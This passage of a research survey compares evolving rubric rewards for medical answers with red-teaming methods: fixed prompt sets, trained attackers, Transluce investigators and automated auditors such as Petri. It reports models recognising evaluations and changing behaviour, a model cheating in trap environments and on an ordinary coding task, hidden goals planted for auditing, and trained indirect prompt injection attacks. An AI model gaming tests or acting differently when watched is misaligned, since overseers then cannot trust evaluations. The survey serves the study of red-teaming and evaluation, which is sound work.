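EvoRubrics trains the model that writes the checklist together with the generator. The two share one base model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. They then used 4,000 HealthBench conversations for reinforcement learning and held out 1,000 harder ones, called HealthBench Hard, for testing.

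At each training step, the generator writes four answers to a question and the criterion writer produces four rubrics, each with about ten weighted criteria. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer with every rubric, giving 16 scores per question. An answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics. The criterion writer's reward for each rubric has four equally weighted parts.

| Part | How the system calculates it |
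|---|---|
| Discrimination | The standard deviation of the four answers' scores under the rubric |
| Diversity | The average difference in meaning between the rubric's criteria, as measured by a separate text model |
| Alignment | The judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how similar the rubric is to the physicians' rubric, divided by 10 |
| Constructiveness | How much the answers improve on the physicians' criteria after the generator revises them using the new rubric |

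If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the discrimination reward is about 0.32. If all four score the same, it is 0.

GRPO updates both models after each step of four questions and 16 answers, so the criterion writer can adjust between steps. By comparison, a round of RLAC on biographies covers 1,200 outputs before either model changes.

EvoRubrics also differs from RLAC in that its criterion writer receives only the question, so it can't target a particular false claim in an answer. Instead, it learns over many steps which kinds of criteria tend to separate the generator's answers. This makes it closer to a changing checklist than to a critic. One advantage over RLAC is that all answers to a question are scored on the same rubrics, so their scores are comparable.

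RLAC rewards its critic for finding a violation, while EvoRubrics rewards its criterion writer partly for separating good answers from bad ones. Suppose all four answers in a group leave out a necessary warning. A critic that could object to omissions would be rewarded for every answer, but a criterion about the warning would give all four the same score and add nothing to the discrimination reward. Rewarding discrimination suits GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group, but it gives the criterion writer little incentive to mention faults that every answer shares, which may be the hardest to remove.

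The discrimination reward also does not depend on which answers are good. A rubric that ranked the four answers in exactly the wrong order could produce scores with the same standard deviation as one that ranked them correctly. Only alignment and constructiveness, which use the physicians' criteria, encourage a correct ranking.

EvoRubrics has no validity filter, and one of its published rubrics penalizes sound medical advice. The question asks for urgent warning signs of severe throat swelling. The rubric deducts 7 points from an answer that lists specific signs such as stridor, a harsh sound caused by a narrowed airway, and another 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. An answer that met all four positive criteria but also included both would score 19 out of 32.

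The two minus signs are probably mistakes. The criterion writer's prompt specifies nearly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, but this rubric has four positive and seven negative. Reversing the two signs would make it six and five. Averaging over four rubrics reduces the effect of one such mistake, but the discrimination reward doesn't prevent it, because a criterion with the wrong sign still separates answers.

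### EvoRubrics results with Qwen3-4B

The table shows the share of attainable points earned on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench Hard and RaR-Medicine. Language models generated the criteria for RaR-Medicine. The last column covers FollowBench, a general test of instruction following, and shows the percentage of instructions for which the answer met every constraint.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
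|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.48 | 56.04 | 47.76 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.75 | 45.67 | 38.76 |
| Physicians' fixed criteria | 27.75 | 42.16 | 32.50 |
| Evolving criteria | 36.64 | 60.50 | 53.92 |
| Evolving criteria, no human anchor | 34.00 | 41.70 | 34.47 |

The evolving criteria beat the physicians' fixed criteria by almost 9 points on HealthBench Hard, even though that test uses physicians' criteria. But the full version of EvoRubrics still uses the physicians' rubrics in two of the four parts of the criterion writer's reward, so the result shows that training can make better use of human criteria than adding up their points does.

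Some of the gain also doesn't depend on evolving the criterion writer. When Ding and colleagues froze it, the generator still did better on HealthBench Hard than with the physicians' fixed criteria, although not as well as with the full method. One possible reason is that four rubrics provide about 40 criteria per question, while the physicians provided about 12.

Outdated criteria are probably not the main explanation. Ding and colleagues argue that fixed rubrics stop being useful once most answers satisfy them, but the generator trained on the physicians' criteria earned less than 28% of the points on the test. Although the test cases are harder than the training cases, a model scoring that low probably still had things to learn from those criteria.

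The last row is a better test of whether learned criteria can replace human-written ones, because that setup removes the alignment reward and measures constructiveness by improvement on the criterion writer's own rubric. The generator still reached 34.00 on HealthBench Hard, but it scored lower than the untrained model on RaR-Medicine (41.70, down from 56.04) and FollowBench (34.47, down from 47.76).

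The missing anchor is only one cause of the low scores. Fine-tuning had already lowered them to 45.67 and 38.76 before reinforcement learning began, and training on the physicians' fixed criteria left them about as low as training without an anchor. Only the full version recovered the losses, so neither human criteria nor evolving criteria were enough by themselves to preserve the model's other abilities.

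Even the version without an anchor had some human guidance, because the criterion writer's prompt uses HealthBench's point range and its five categories, such as accuracy and completeness. This may have helped the criterion writer produce criteria similar to those in the test.

DeepSeek-V3.2 served as judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the improvement could be specific to that judge, the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubric rewards. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Their version of Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics method scored 8.04 on HealthBench Hard with Qwen3-4B but 37.74 with Qwen3-8B, a difference large enough to suggest that single runs can go badly wrong. Evolving criteria also had a smaller advantage over the physicians' fixed ones with Qwen3-8B, scoring 42.27 to 38.33.

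Training only slightly improved the criterion writer's ability to guide a judge. On RubricBench, a judge using rubrics from the trained 4-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 51.9% of the time, up from 48.9% before training. That is still close to chance, so criteria that help a generator improve do not necessarily predict which answer people prefer. The method also requires more computing. Training Qwen3-8B took 60.5 hours with EvoRubrics, 78% longer than the 33.9 hours with fixed criteria.

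### Extending a human checklist during training

OnlineRubrics keeps the human checklist and adds to it. For each prompt, the current generator writes eight answers, and an earlier version of it writes eight more. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and turns important differences into new criteria. Each new criterion has to come from something in one of the two answers. The system then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to use alongside the original ones.

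Rezaei and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound. Assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the checklist contains only some of them. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the training update that the full set would give and $g_{\text{list}}$ the one that the checklist gives, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{list}} \rVert \le G \sum_{k \in \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

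where $w_k$ is the weight of a missing criterion and $G$ measures how strongly the answers' probabilities respond to changes in the model. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. An invalid criterion doesn't, and it can introduce an error of its own.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column gives the score on human-written criteria for new prompts. The other two columns come from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

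| Training | Human criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Model-written criteria | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human criteria | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human criteria plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human criteria plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Across both datasets, human criteria did better than model-written ones on seven of nine measures, and adding criteria from pairs helped further. However, much of the raw improvement on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer answers. The raw score rose from 46.4 to 55.0, but the length-corrected score rose only from 28.0 to 30.4, and on that corrected score, training on human criteria alone brought no gain over the untrained model.

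The table may also understate what a model can learn from single answers. In the single-answer version, o3-mini read only answers from the original model, while in the paired version it also read answers from the current one. Some of the advantage of pairs could come from seeing the generator's latest mistakes, which RLAC's critic also sees.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trains a criterion writer and a judge to predict which answers people prefer, so people compare answers instead of writing criteria. In *SibylSense*, Xu, Potje and colleagues freeze the criterion writer and give it a memory of criteria that separated reference answers from the generator's answers. They then train the generator to satisfy the current criteria, so the system has to find new ones.

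### Dividing the work between experts and models

A learned critic suits tasks such as factual writing and code, where everyone agrees on the requirement but there are too many possible faults to list. In Code-A1, the learned tests for code did at least as well as the dataset's existing tests, which may not have been human-written.

Human-written checklists suit tasks where the hard part is deciding what matters, such as giving medical advice, refusing questions a model shouldn't answer, and handling questions that can't be answered without more information. RubricBench suggests that models often overlook what matters in these tasks when they write their own criteria.

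For many tasks, the most practical approach is to have a model draft the criteria and experts make the final decisions. Hisada and colleagues used GPT-5.5 with web search to propose Japanese versions of HealthBench's criteria and cite sources for them. Specialists accepted 80.7% of the proposals and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians, who didn't know where each criterion came from, then approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. They flagged 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites.

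The model's task was easier than writing a checklist from scratch, because physicians had already chosen what to assess and how many points to give. The specialists also saw the drafts before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. They still had to read all 1,030 criteria, so the model only reduced the work of writing. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise recommend that experts always review generated rubrics.

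A critic could reduce the reviewing too. Physicians could specify which kinds of fault matter and how serious each is, and the critic would look for an instance in each answer. If the validator kept confirming a fault that the checklist didn't cover, physicians could decide whether to add it. They would then review mistakes the generator makes instead of trying to predict them. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tested this combination. If the validator were a language model, physicians would also need to check a sample of its verdicts.

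## Learned criteria compared with fixed red-teaming prompts

Every critic described so far reads answers to prompts that somebody else chose. Wu and colleagues trained their biography critic on texts about 120 people, so it never saw what the generator writes about anyone else. Red-teaming starts with choosing the prompts. In the simplest version, testers write a few hundred or a few thousand in advance, and a scorer marks each response as acceptable or not.

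### What a fixed set measures well

Suppose a developer gives 500 questions to each of two versions of an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The old version fails 50 and the new one fails 35. If the versions had received different random questions, the gap would be only about 1.7 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With the same questions, the developer can look only at those that one version fails and the other passes. If the new version corrects 20 of the old one's failures and introduces five new ones, the gap is three times its standard error.

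A developer can repeat a test a year later with the same red-teaming prompts and scorer, and any clear change in the results must come from the model. A trained critic's detection rate is harder to interpret because it falls both when the model improves and when the critic gets worse. OpenAI uses fixed evaluations to measure known risks and combines them with monitoring and adversarial auditing because each method has gaps (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

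### How a fixed set wears out

Training on a fixed set of questions is the most direct way to make it a less useful test. If the developer trains the assistant on its 50 failures, the failure count drops even if the assistant has learned only those 50 answers. Publishing the questions can have the same effect more slowly, since they may end up in later models' training data. Keeping some questions private delays the problem.

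A fixed set also covers only what its writers thought of. A model with a perfect score on 500 questions could still fail on up to 0.6% of similar questions (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 in a million. The score gives no estimate of the failure rate on questions unlike those in the set.

Models may also recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour as a result, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls evaluation awareness. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, meaning that awareness of a test seemed to shape a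 concrete choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

The system card gives little idea of how the model's choices changed, which is cheema's main complaint. The figure also comes from audits in which another model makes up the scenarios, so fresh prompts alone don't prevent recognition.

Recognizing a test can change a model's results in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI's tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and the effect reversed when the stated objective was wrong.

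*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, the bias that testers usually fear. The model took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of one trap environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). The line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

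Across a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the next-lowest model's rate. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a trap. The author calls these findings tentative, and they rest on few environments. If they hold up, the model's low cheating rate on the traps partly reflects its ability to recognise them.

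### Three ways to search one assistant

In this example, the medicine assistant has two faults. When someone asks in English for the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen, it correctly says 4 grams for a healthy adult, but wrongly adds that the cold remedy NyQuil contains none. A reader who trusts that answer could take too much. When someone asks the same question in Portuguese, the assistant says 6 grams.

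A fixed set of English questions, with a scorer that compares the stated dose with the limit, exposes neither fault. The English answer passes because the scorer checks only the dose, and the set contains no Portuguese question. But if the assistant started to say 6 grams in English, the set would catch it every time.

A learned attacker is a model trained to write prompts that make the assistant fail. It can find only the faults that its scorer detects. If it earns a reward whenever the scorer finds a dose above 4 grams, it may discover that questions in Portuguese elicit such doses. But it will never learn to elicit the claim about NyQuil, because an answer with that claim and the right dose earns no reward.

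A critic reads the ordinary English answer and proposes a criterion that the answer's claim about NyQuil must be true. The validator checks the claim against the label and confirms the fault, although nobody had listed cold remedies as a risk. If all the sampled questions are in English, the critic can't find the wrong dose in the Portuguese answer, and more training won't help because it never sees that answer.

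The critic has an advantage when the assistant recognises tests, because the critic can assess answers to real users' questions. A fixed prompt set or an attacker can't do this, since both have to give the assistant their own prompts.

### Attackers with a criterion for each goal

Learned attackers for language models go back at least to 2022, when Perez and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it when a classifier labeled the target's response toxic. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the weakness of this design: the attacker finds one attack that works and repeats it with small changes.

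In a method developed at OpenAI, a language model first writes many different goals, each with its own criterion. For example, the harmless goal "persuade the user to do daily exercise" has the criterion "urges daily exercise". The attacker then writes a prompt for the goal, the target responds, and another language model estimates the probability that the response meets the criterion, which serves as a reward.

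This resembles a critic's criterion, but Beutel and colleagues fix the criterion before the target has written anything, whereas a critic chooses it after reading the output. Their attack succeeds when the criterion is met, while a critic succeeds when the output fails it.

Three further rewards encourage the attacker to stay close to an example written for the goal, to differ from its earlier attempts at the same goal, and to keep its prompts short. Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards, so the attacker can't make up for neglecting one by doing well on another.

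They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals that involved unsafe content, making ten attempts at each. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the response. For each trained attacker, the table gives averages over three training runs. The variety score is based on how similar the attacks are to each other, and higher values mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
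|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Filter as the only success reward (2022 design) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Added penalty for repeating earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Criterion for each goal | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Criterion, and reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Criterion, and reward for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new methods succeed somewhat less often but produce much more varied attacks. However, when success was judged by each goal's own criterion instead of the filter, the attacker in the fourth row succeeded only 15% of the time, and the two below it only 3%. These attackers had mostly learned to trigger the filter with whatever unsafe content was easiest to obtain.

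The reward formula helps explain this. Beutel and colleagues averaged the filter's score and the criterion's score, so an attack that triggered the filter but had nothing to do with the goal could still get half the maximum reward. Multiplying the scores would have given such an attack almost no reward, but it would have left an attacker early in training, when nearly all its attacks fail, with very little reward to learn from.

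The criterion worked better when it was the only measure of success. Beutel and colleagues also trained attackers for indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or a tool's output to make the model do something the user never requested. No general filter can judge these attacks, because the same response may be right for one user and wrong for another. The trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained one, even though they had practised on web pages and the test used the output of other tools.

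### Transluce's investigators

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains attackers, called investigators, that take a desired behaviour as input and write prompts to elicit it. In one example, the investigator receives the question "Why do veins appear blue?" and the answer "due to deoxygenated blood", a common misconception. It must write a prompt that leads the target model to give an explanation with that answer, and a verifier model judges whether it has succeeded.

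Working backwards from a response to a prompt is hard, but training examples are easy to generate by running the target on ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues recorded the target's responses to such prompts and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. They then used DPO to train the investigator to favour whichever of two prompts made the desired response more likely.

After this step, some investigators mostly asked the target to repeat the desired text. That counts as a success but shows little about the target. Li and colleagues responded with further rounds of training on the reward

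$$\log p_m(y|x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{prev}}(x|y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the desired response and $p_m(y|x)$ the target's probability of giving it. The second term, $p_{\text{prev}}(x|y)$, is the probability that investigators from earlier rounds would have written the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An approach that earlier investigators already used therefore earns less. RLAC's critic gets no bonus for finding new faults, but a developer could subtract a similar penalty for criteria that earlier critics would have proposed.

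The investigators obtained harmful responses from Llama-3.1 8B for every item in a subset of AdvBench, a fixed list of harmful requests, and from the larger Llama-3.3 70B for 98% of them. Their success rate was 85% for false statements and more than 80% for a set of abnormal behaviours drawn from a psychology manual. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates also show only that a suitable prompt exists and do not measure how likely a user is to write one.

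Transluce's later work addresses this second limit. Its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes both agents that write realistic prompts and a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a stated criterion. This is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If one response in 10,000 shows it, a hundred samples have only about a 1% chance of including an example, so the agent almost never earns a reward. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that a separate model proposes responses instead, which gives a smoother reward and a bound on the true rate.

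### Automated auditors

Automated auditing tools extend the search from single prompts to whole scenarios. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and talks to the target over many turns, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the January 2026 version, which added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for the target to recognise. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported that development moved to an independent non-profit in May. Petri 3.0, released the same month, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

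Petri tests for behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. Like a learned attacker, its auditor can adapt the scenario to the target's replies, although it can do so without being trained. Petri also has a learned attacker's limits, since a false claim about NyQuil made by mistake fits none of those categories.

Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses by planting a fault in a model and asking the auditor to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's investigator agent, which tended to fixate on its first ideas, identified a planted hidden goal in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Only four independent runs would reach 43% if the combining step kept every correct finding, so either the agents tend to miss the goal for the same reasons or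 the combining step discards some correct findings.

*AuditBench* (2026) applies the same idea to a collection of models with hidden behaviours. It runs an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 sixteen times for each model and set of tools. The most useful tools had a helper model write many different prompts and then showed the investigator all the target's responses. This fits the medicine example, where reading the English answers, however skilfully, doesn't reveal the Portuguese dose.

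### How to compare the methods fairly

Wu and colleagues did not compare their critic with fixed red-teaming prompts, and neither Beutel and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a critic that proposes criteria, so the designs can be compared only indirectly. RLAC's trained critic found a fault in about 40% of its checks on biographies, and Beutel and colleagues' attackers succeeded up to 96% of the time. These rates don't show which design works better, because the critic had to find errors in ordinary text while the attackers could choose their prompts.

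A fair comparison could start with the number of confirmed faults per check, with the same budget for every method. An attacker needs a new response for each attempt, whereas a critic can make several proposals about one response, so researchers should count both responses and verdicts, and report training compute separately. They also need to decide in advance how to score repeated attempts. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts at each goal, the difference between the 2022 design and their own multi-step method disappeared because both reached 100%.

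A count of confirmed faults is of little use without a measure of variety, since the attacker with 96% success may have found much the same weakness hundreds of times. Text similarity is a poor way to tell how many different faults were found. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long prompts because an attacker could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text. They also found that attacks from the method in the third row of the table looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher score. A better rule would treat two failures as one fault if the same correction would remove both. Fifty differently worded denials that NyQuil contains acetaminophen would then count as one fault.

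Severity needs a separate rating, ideally from people who don't know which method found the fault. How often a fault occurs also matters. The critic finds faults in ordinary answers, so the developer can estimate their frequency directly. A fault found by an attacker may be severe but almost never occur in normal use, or it may affect every Portuguese speaker.

The false alarm rate is the easiest measure to overlook. Beutel and colleagues used automated graders to train and evaluate their attackers. They warn that an attacker can then appear successful because it has found a weakness in the grader instead of the target. A second validator not used in training, or human review of a sample, would expose some of these cases.

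Researchers could compare the two methods directly by planting faults in one generator, including some that appear in ordinary answers and others that only unusual prompts trigger. Each method would get the same number of responses and verdicts. A method's coverage would be the share of planted faults it found, and a run on an unaltered copy would measure how often it falsely reported those faults. The results would depend on the mix of faults, because a generator with mostly prompt-dependent faults would favour red-teaming.

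### Choosing prompts and criteria together

An attacker and a critic search for different things, so a developer can use both. Adding an attacker $\pi_a$, which chooses the prompt $s$, to the earlier game between the generator $\pi$ and the critic $\pi_c$ gives

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi_a,\,\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

The attacker might write to the medicine assistant in Portuguese, and the critic would then flag the 6-gram dose. Because the attacker is rewarded for any confirmed fault, it no longer needs a scorer that looks only for excessive doses. A simpler version would train neither model and would use a critic to review transcripts from an existing tool such as Petri.

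The combination makes validity harder to check. An answer to an ordinary question about NyQuil must be true. But if the attacker asks for a short story in which a pharmacist gives bad advice, the task may require a false claim, and a validator that checks claims only against the drug's label would still confirm a fault. The attacker would soon learn to request such stories. The validity filter therefore has to read the prompt as well as the output, and it should also reject prompts about medicines for which the validator has no information.

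When the attacker and critic share one reward, it is also hard to tell which of them earned it. The developer can run the same critic on ordinary prompts and reward the attacker only for the additional confirmed faults that its own prompts produce. However the attacker is rewarded, the generator's training should keep some ordinary prompts, or the generator may improve on strange questions but get worse at common ones.

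The developer can store the prompt and criterion from each confirmed fault. Code-A1 does something similar with failed tests in its Mistake Book. The developer can then train on half of the stored pairs and keep the other half private, as a new fixed set to test whether the next version of the assistant still gives the wrong dose in Portuguese.
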